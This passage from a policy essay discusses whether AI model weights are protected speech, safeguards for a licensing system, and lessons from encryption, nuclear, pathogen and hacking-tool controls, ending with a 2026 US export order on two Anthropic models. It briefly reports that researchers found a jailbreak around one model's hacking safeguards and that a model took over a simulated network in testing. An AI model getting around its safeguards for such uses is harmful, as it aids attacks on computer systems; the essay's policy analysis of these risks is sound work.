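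The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate, just as musicians use scores that few other people can read. This did not settle whether Junger could publish his code, because courts also consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and national security can outweigh free speech. But the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly. Because the rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the government had met that standard.

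In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) takes the principle of the two cases to be that code can be speech, but some code is not. The common summary, "code is speech", claims too much. He cites a later case in which a court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order that was aimed at what the program did and barred its distribution.

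He also repeats the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, which is that a padlock is not speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain it. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and every act.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are much further from speech than Bernstein's program was. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and see what it does, but nobody can do that with billions of numbers, even with years of training. People do not exchange weights to tell each other things, and they use them mainly to direct a machine. In his view, weights resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit had declined to rule on.

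Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, adds that a training process produces the weights automatically, so no human writes them. The three were defending a California bill, later vetoed, that would have stopped developers from publishing some models that could help cause mass casualties. They argued that such a law restricts weights because of what the weights do, and compared it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct.

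*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. Paradis considers the algorithms that run a model to be instructions, but the weights to be data about an enormous body of human writing. Developers choose that writing and decide how much each part should count. The Supreme Court protects such choices when a newspaper editor makes them, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it indicated that they can remain protected when a social media company uses algorithms to carry them out. Paradis argues that the weights carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

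Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read weights by noting that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the government could not ban a song because it came on one. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on unreadability alone. But a disc player recovers the song a musician recorded, whereas a model produces text its developer never wrote or imagined. The better argument against protecting weights as speech is that people distribute them mostly so that others can run the model as a tool.

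Researchers learn a lot by studying published weights, but Kerr's padlock argument applies here too. Users have a stronger claim. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects what AI models write, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but he thinks this would seldom happen because most people use AI through a company's servers. Such access is a poor substitute for running the model privately when a hospital cannot send patient records to another company, or when a dissident does not want anyone to record their questions.

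How strongly the government must justify a law against publishing model weights depends on whether publishing them counts as speech. If it is pure speech, the law would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more than it needs to. If weights are mainly functional, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and gives the government more room in pursuing it. If publishing weights is not speech at all, the First Amendment would rarely apply.

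A narrow law might survive either test. Paradis himself says strict scrutiny does not always defeat laws about national security. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think weights are probably unprotected, but they also plan for a court disagreeing. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching terrorist groups peaceful conflict resolution, because any help could free up resources for violence. They think a court could treat help with biological weapons the same way. Thorlin (2026) is less confident, and argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

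Under *Junger*, the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them, which could be hard to do for hacking. If the government banned an American company from publishing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company could reply that attackers already have Kimi. The government would have a better case against the first model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, if it had evidence of that ability. Paradis's argument would also give less protection to a model trained on genetic sequences, since he limits it to models of language.

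As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is speech. According to Mark and Scher, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software in general is speech as of September 2025. The nearest recent case concerns a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the ban because the state's interest in protecting people from such images clearly outweighed xAI's objections. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the judge for holding xAI's delay of almost three months in suing against the company. The ban covers a particular use of AI, and the refusal to suspend it does not settle whether weights are speech.

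### Safeguards for a licensing system

A government does not have to wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech before it licenses them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that their status is unclear, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because the protections would limit abuse and careless decisions either way, and would give the system a better chance of surviving in court if weights turn out to be speech.

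The protections come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case that the Ninth Circuit used to test the encryption rules. Mark and Scher list four requirements, and the rules failed all of them.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in the late 1990s | What a licence for weights could require |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Exports had to be "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" | A published list of dangerous capabilities, with the test results that count as evidence of each |
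| A quick decision | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred a case to the President | A fixed deadline, after which the developer may publish |
| Review by a court | None | A prompt hearing before a judge who can see secret evidence |
| The burden of proof on the government | Officials could refuse a licence without going to court | Officials must go to court and prove that the danger justifies the restriction |

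The last requirement can fit with asking developers of leading models to show evidence of safety before release, although the two seem to conflict. A law could require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, but still require the government to persuade a judge that the results justify a ban.

Speed is a harder problem, because a government that loses control of weights for a single day may never regain it, whereas a film censor who loses in court has only delayed a film. *Freedman* partly allows for this by letting officials hold up publication for a short, fixed period while a court decides. The period would have to be very short to be worthwhile. When other developers catch up in five months, a 90-day review uses up more than half the lead, and an appeal could easily last longer than the lead itself.

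American practice in 2026 falls well short of these standards. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's arrangements for the most capable models as a licensing system in all but name. In October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An unpublished standard is hard for developers to follow and for judges to apply.

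Unclear powers also make it easier for officials to retaliate against companies. Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) recounts how Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a national security risk after it refused his demands about what Claude should be able to do. Anthropic sued and won a significant ruling in August. The case was not about model weights, but an official who can punish a company for disagreeing could also refuse it a licence. Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) argues more broadly that politicians have moved quickly to limit AI companies but left few clear limits on the government's power to punish them.

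### What people lose when a government decides what they may publish

The First Amendment binds only American governments, and it cannot settle whether any government should have the power to stop developers from publishing models. A Chinese developer cannot invoke it, but if the Chinese government stopped that developer from publishing a model, users would lose just as much as if the American government had stopped an American developer.

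Mill argued in *On Liberty* that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it, because they lose either a truth or the chance to understand why the opinion is false. Science likewise depends on openness, because outsiders find mistakes that the author and the authorities have missed. Government experts designed the Clipper chip in secret, and an outsider who examined it found its flaw. Cryptographers trust the ciphers in common use largely because many people have tried and failed to break them.

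Censorship also makes its own mistakes hard to find, because few people can check whether a suppressed method is really dangerous. And people who need official permission to publish learn to avoid annoying officials, even when nobody threatens them, as the software companies did in the 1990s.

These arguments are weaker for instructions than for opinions. Mill thought people should be free to write that corn dealers starve the poor, but not to shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where nobody would have time to answer. Detailed directions for making a virus are more dangerous, because they work no matter how well anyone argues against them. Few people would think a society less free for keeping such directions secret. A federal court took a similar view in 1979 when it temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

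Withholding a model's weights suppresses less knowledge than withholding a scientific paper, because nobody can learn a method by reading them. But models are becoming a common way to look things up and to write. If only a few licensed companies may offer them, a government can influence what everyone else reads by pressuring those companies. Paradis describes how Chinese officials audit models' training data and answers, and how developers keep lists of sensitive terms, including "Winnie the Pooh". At present, people in both the United States and China who object to one company's model can download another.

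This suggests that a government with good evidence of danger should restrict as little as it can. It could block the publication of one model's weights and leave people free to publish source code, test results, papers about how the model works, and criticism of the restriction. Some papers would be dangerous in themselves, but the government should have to justify suppressing each one separately.

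### Where the comparison with encryption fails

The encryption controls of the 1990s are better evidence that controls on software are futile than that fears about software are exaggerated, though supporters of open weights often treat them as proof of both. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's plans, but the criminal still has to carry them out by other means, and the police can still search houses and question witnesses. An AI model may carry out much of a cyberattack itself. It may also help people break encryption, and Anthropic limited such work in December 2026.

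Encryption also gives defenders an unusual advantage. Making a key one bit longer adds almost no work for the user but doubles the work for an attacker who has to try every key. AI doesn't guarantee defenders a similar advantage, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first.

Strong encryption was also much easier to recreate than a leading AI model. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, and one short program fitted on a shirt. Printing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B compactly, at 750 to a page, would take 540 million pages. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so a government that acts before publication has far fewer people to control than it had in the 1990s. After publication, it has the same problem it had with PGP, which is stopping copies from spreading.

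The lesson of FREAK and Logjam applies to some AI policies more than others. The damage came from weak encryption that the government had encouraged companies to build into ordinary products. Refusing to publish a model doesn't create such a weakness. A law requiring every model to contain a police backdoor would be much closer to the mistake of the 1990s, because criminals might find the backdoor too. Filters have a milder version of the problem. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that they can also hinder defenders.

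Finally, wrongly allowing the release of a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than wrongly relaxing controls on encryption. If the United States was wrong to relax its controls on encryption in 2000, it lost some intelligence and made some criminals harder to catch. If a government is wrong to allow the release of a model that can help someone start a pandemic, millions of people could die. The success of online shopping and private messaging since 2000 is good evidence that the United States was right about encryption, but it is little evidence of how often releasing such a model would turn out well.

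## Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and hacking tools

Encryption controls failed largely because anyone could copy the software. Governments have done better with some other dangerous technologies. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Their record is mixed on dangerous pathogens and poor on hacking tools.

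### Counting uranium and plutonium

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain an explosion, and separating it takes a large plant full of specialised machines. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. A government that wants to stop others from building a bomb can therefore watch a fairly small number of sites and suppliers, no matter how much physics those others know.

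Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, audit the nuclear material that plants hold. A plant's operator declares how much it has. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras, and return later to check whether any is missing. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. The method works because stealing plutonium leaves less of it at the plant. Checking for missing material would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place.

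The inspections are part of a bargain. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026), the treaty took effect in 1970 and recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a device before 1967. Under Article II of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons, accept them from anyone or seek help in making them. In return, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accept inspection, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

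The second promise is the main attraction for many members. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that countries go to the IAEA for help with everything from radiotherapy to power plants. He doubts that an AI agency would have as much to offer. Companies already sell access to AI models around the world, and some publish the weights for free.

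### The hydrogen bomb article

Governments have also tried to keep bomb-making knowledge secret, with less success. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, but a French team published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which judged that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Soviet spies later stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. President Truman and many of his aides thought the Soviet Union would need decades to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

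The best-known attempt to suppress such knowledge in court came 30 years later. In March 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". Its writer, Howard Morland, said his information was already public and that citizens needed it to form opinions about nuclear weapons. The magazine's editor wanted to show that official secrecy did not keep the country safe.

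In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren banned publication of the technical parts of Morland's article. He accepted that some of the information might be public, but found ideas in the article that he could not find elsewhere. He also pointed out that it takes skill to pick out the relevant facts from a mass of public ones, and Morland had done that work for his readers. One could give the same reply today to a developer who says that a model only repeats what is already online.

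Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work, but he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He said it takes a large, advanced industry and talented scientists. The magazine's side argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren answered that delay can matter a great deal, and gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 missiles, which came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War.

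Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly banning the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The problem with this reasoning is that it hardly depends on how likely the war is, which Warren never estimated. The invented pandemic figures earlier raised the same problem.

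The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. During that time the magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift it, arguing that "the secret is out", and Warren refused. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the secret for himself. The government then gave up, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that Morland's article came out in November.

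Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, when The Progressive published Howard Morland's article on how it works. Since then only India and North Korea have claimed to test one, and many experts doubt India's claim. Publication seems to have made little difference, because a government that read the article still needed the nuclear material and the industry to build a bomb. A person who downloads an AI model's weights has the tool itself rather than a description of it. The weights may be nearly everything an attacker needs for a cyberattack, but a biological attack also requires a laboratory, so in that case they are closer to Morland's article.

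### What nuclear controls have cost and achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty and the inspections are probably only part of the explanation, because American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. The controls also involved sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use, which may have backfired in places. India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that some critics think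 shared technology has led countries to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

Inspection works much better at declared sites than at hidden ones. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that the IAEA relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover secret work in Iraq and Iran, and that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But the IAEA learned from Iraq, and countries began to sign additional agreements that give inspectors more access.

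Iran shows how enforcement can stall. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation and refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, so the IAEA could not determine what had happened to the nuclear material there. In September 2026, the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that the report will have little effect, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action. Iran had already deadlocked the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May, the third in a row to fail over a single regional dispute (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

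*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still considers this system the most successful model available for a dangerous technology. That seems right, but the system has succeeded with a material that very few organisations can make.

### Dangerous pathogens

A pathogen is harder to control than plutonium because a laboratory can grow any amount of it from a single sample. An inspector therefore cannot detect a theft by weighing what is left.

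Governments mostly try to control who holds samples of dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it can keep any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks the people who handle them. Congress tightened these rules after someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001 and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who would have passed most checks on access. The stricter rules also slowed legitimate research. Beatrice Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that each paper on anthrax or Ebola had come to cost two to five times as much.

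Countries have promised not to make biological weapons, under a convention that took effect in 1975. But *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that the convention still has no effective way to check whether they comply. The Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. Trager thinks the convention was valuable anyway, because scientists could not openly admit to working on such weapons, though he accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without it. He adds that the convention was fairly easy to agree on because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons.

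The hardest dispute was over publication. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. The natural virus rarely passed between people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. The researchers said their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics feared that someone would copy the experiments, or that a modified virus would escape.

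In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions of the two papers but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The editors took the request seriously but wanted a way for legitimate scientists to get the missing details. Nobody managed to set up such a system. Officials would have had to decide which researchers around the world qualified and stop hundreds of them from passing the details on. In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

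The board reconsidered in March, after the authors revised their papers and explained the risks and benefits more fully. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers were out by the end of June, about six months after the board's original advice.

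In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the research, which they extended to about a year while governments worked on safety rules. They could agree because the field was small and most of them knew each other. A pause among AI developers would need the consent of competing companies in countries that distrust each other.

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. The pause affected about 20 existing projects, and officials later let roughly half of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals one by one. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed,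 and to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind in the meantime.

These rules had force because most of the scientists needed government money, but they did much less to restrain privately funded laboratories. The companies that train leading AI models fund the work themselves, so a government would need to restrain them by law instead of through grant conditions.

No known attack has used either H5N1 paper. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, since few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out such an attack, and a single one could be disastrous. Physical control of pathogens is also getting harder. In 2018 Canadian researchers published the method they had used to recreate an extinct relative of smallpox from mail-order DNA. Such work is one reason governments want DNA suppliers to screen orders.

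### Hacking tools and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Hacking tools are the most similar of the three to AI weights. They are files, and defenders also use many of them to test their own systems.

In the early 2010s, researchers found that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, responded in December 2013 by adding controls related to "intrusion software", defined as software designed to evade a computer's defences and then take data or change how the computer behaves. The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

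That last part applied to far more people than the group intended. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually proves it by writing a program that exploits it and sending that to the software's maker. The explanation of how the exploit works could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the maker was abroad, the researcher might need an export licence to warn it. A company might also need one for its engineers in two countries to discuss an attack in progress.

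The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, and security companies objected. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that gives researchers prizes for revealing flaws, because it could not be sure of complying with the export rules. The United States shelved its draft and asked the other countries to change the text. In December 2017 they exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original amendment.

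The control did little to stop the spyware trade. Italy gave the company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it only the following year, after a leak had exposed the company's customers. Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, follows the arrangement's lists but is not a member. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 49 spyware vendors in 2024. Export licensing only blocks sales that a government does not approve, and some governments approved them.

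Exempting work based on its purpose was a sensible fix, because a researcher who sends a report to Microsoft knows who will receive it and why. A developer who publishes a model's weights doesn't know who will receive them or why, so an equivalent exemption for AI would have to apply to particular users of a closed model, or to small groups who receive the weights privately.

In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, talks among governments, companies and campaigners about the trade in commercial hacking tools. It aims to encourage responsible use rather than ban the tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments supported a code of practice. They agreed, among other things, to supervise their own use of such tools, to consider a seller's conduct before buying from it, and to protect legitimate security research. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among the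 original supporters of the process. The code's most useful addition is that it addresses governments as customers whose spending supports the market, a role that export controls had mostly not covered. It is less useful against tools that people can download free.

Even careful holders can lose control of a hacking tool. America's National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret in order to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for doing so. Four weeks later, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

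Kapoor and Narayanan see a more hopeful precedent in programs that search automatically for software flaws. These have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, and that teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Their comparison is incomplete, because the older programs found flaws but left a person to plan and carry out the attack, whereas AISI watched Kimi K3.1 Pro take over a whole simulated network.

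### Where AI fits

Training a leading model should be considered separately from running a published one, because a government may be able to control the training but have almost no control over the running.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Hacking tools | Training a leading AI model | Running a published AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Samples, equipment and skill | Almost none | Large numbers of advanced chips | Some chips, which people can rent |
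| Cost of copying | Very high, since each bomb needs more material | Low for a skilled laboratory | Almost zero | Hundreds of millions of dollars to train another | Almost zero |
| Number of holders | Nine countries | Hundreds of laboratories or more | Unknown, but very many | A small number of companies | Anyone who downloads it |
| Ease of verification | Good at declared sites, poor at hidden ones | Poor | Very poor | Possible at large data centres, but untested | Nearly impossible on private machines |
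| Share of benign use | None for bombs, high for reactors and medicine | High in research | High for testing tools, low for spyware | High | High |
| Result of controls | Slow spread, at high cost | Few known attacks, with slower research | Continued spread, with disruption to defenders | Some delay to rivals | Little effect after publication |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium because both depend on an input that is hard to produce. Large data centres are also easy to see. One that Amazon is developing beside an American nuclear power station is to use 960 megawatts, about as much as a large reactor produces. Hatz cites an analysis by Baker, who thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for some nuclear treaties if inspectors focus on chips and researchers develop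 the methods in time.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has at least three weak points, and Hatz reports that even researchers who favour control through chips accept two of them. The first is that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The second is that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone copy something that was expensive to produce.

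The third is that a bomb needs roughly as much fissile material as it did decades ago, so an old limit on uranium is still useful. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a limit on chips would need regular tightening to have the same effect. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly note that nobody had to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

### Who uses which comparison

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the fullest case for the nuclear comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, recording where each one is and carrying out inspections to catch smugglers. They argue that rival powers could cooperate on this because all of them fear terrorists, and they cite as a precedent how the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

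They want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other "rogue actors", which is a narrower aim than the comparison suggests. They consider it implausible to keep weights safe from a rival superpower, because the necessary secrecy would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Weights that anyone can download are, in their words, "irreversibly proliferated", so they propose an international agreement not to publish any model as capable as an expert virologist.

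That proposal would have to include China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues hope American controls on chips would encourage China to guard its own chips. They might, but China could also see the controls as an attempt to hold it back. Hatz cites work on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. An agreement limited to virology has a better chance, because no government gains much from letting strangers start a pandemic.

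Arms-control scholars disagree about how far their methods apply to AI. Shaw and colleagues think treaties are poorly suited to AI because they work best on things inspectors can count. They want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint before dangerous capabilities are public. In April 2026 they brought more than 100 people together in California to start that work, and the conference produced seven principles but no binding limits.

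Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that nuclear-style inspections are not enough once people can run a strong model on their own machines. They suggest taxing each model according to how much it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, as some governments tax carbon. This would give developers a reason to test their models and limit the most dangerous ones. But someone would have to put a price on a very unlikely catastrophe, and countries that wanted to attract developers could choose not to collect the tax.

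Trager is more optimistic about controlling software. Discussing autonomous weapons, he accepts that software spreads easily by copying but thinks a regime able to punish offenders could still greatly reduce its spread. He worries most about the great powers, and told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which they had agreed to limit a technology they considered very important to their security and could not replace. Dodge and Hochberg oppose such limits outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), stressing that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If Trager is right about the history, governments are more likely to agree to keep dangerous models from criminals than to give them up themselves.

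Kapoor and Narayanan reject the nuclear comparison for AI because AI requires no material as hard to bypass as enriched uranium. They also think a system that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle, because one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it. They prefer the example of computer security. That example fits hacking better than disease, for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave about patches and vaccines.

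*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Michael Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a close match. He thought the most useful comparison would depend on which danger arose. Hatz adds that a poor comparison can still be useful, because a policy that succeeded for a known reason will probably fail where that reason is absent.

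One such reason was that the governments negotiating over nuclear weapons had all seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima. Even so, they took 25 years to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force. AI has caused no comparable disaster. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told CyberScoop in 2023 that agreement on strong controls might come only when the danger was much clearer, and asked whether waiting was really necessary.

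## What governments can restrict, and what escapes them

Nuclear inspections are possible because few organisations can make plutonium or enriched uranium. A government that wants to restrict AI also needs something scarce to control. It can give orders to the few companies that run leading closed models, limit sales of the chips that developers train on, or try to stop rivals from copying a model's answers. It can also ban particular models or tools. But most of these measures don't constrain the lawbreakers they are meant to stop.

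### The order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

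According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. His letter was prompted by a report that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The report apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic replied that researchers had used the jailbreak to find only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. If so, the jailbreak added little risk, but outsiders could not check this, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in defending its product. The Decoder noted the irony that the company had spent months warning how dangerous these models were.

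Lutnick cited a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets it require a licence when something might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown saw three legal problems:

- Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. The department had itself taken the view that remote use of software was not an export, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
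- The law covers technology that people need to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify any item for which people needed these models.
- The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown still thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of misuse a factual basis. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

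Other critics objected to how the government had acted. The Commerce Department often sends chipmakers private letters saying they need a licence to supply a particular customer. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented, and notes that the government did not publish the order or explain why it had singled out Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Some people suspected retaliation, because the government was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to end.

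The government lifted its controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated June 26, which let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick also used the letter to welcome Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for releasing such models. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The public therefore cannot tell how much the decision reflected a fall in the danger and how much it reflected Anthropic's greater cooperation.

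A government can restrict a closed model quickly. In this case, one letter took two models off the market worldwide, which was possible only because Anthropic controlled the servers. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the order on June 12 would have come too late. The order also did not cover equivalent models from other companies, such as the later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Export licences for weights

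Lutnick had to stretch the idea of an export to cover people typing questions into a website. Sending a file of weights to another country fits the idea much better. In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, the Biden administration had written a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for some trusted companies. According to King & Spalding, another law firm, the rule excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations and all open-weight models.

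Open-weight models were exempt because American export law generally does not cover technology that someone has already made public. Oddly, this meant a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to release them to the whole world. Exempting files that are already on a public website makes some sense, since nobody gains from licensing them, but the rule also did nothing to stop developers from publishing them in the first place.

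Like a limit on chips, the threshold would also have needed regular lowering, and each cut would have covered more developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version of DeepSeek R1 that matched it with far less computation were both well below the threshold.

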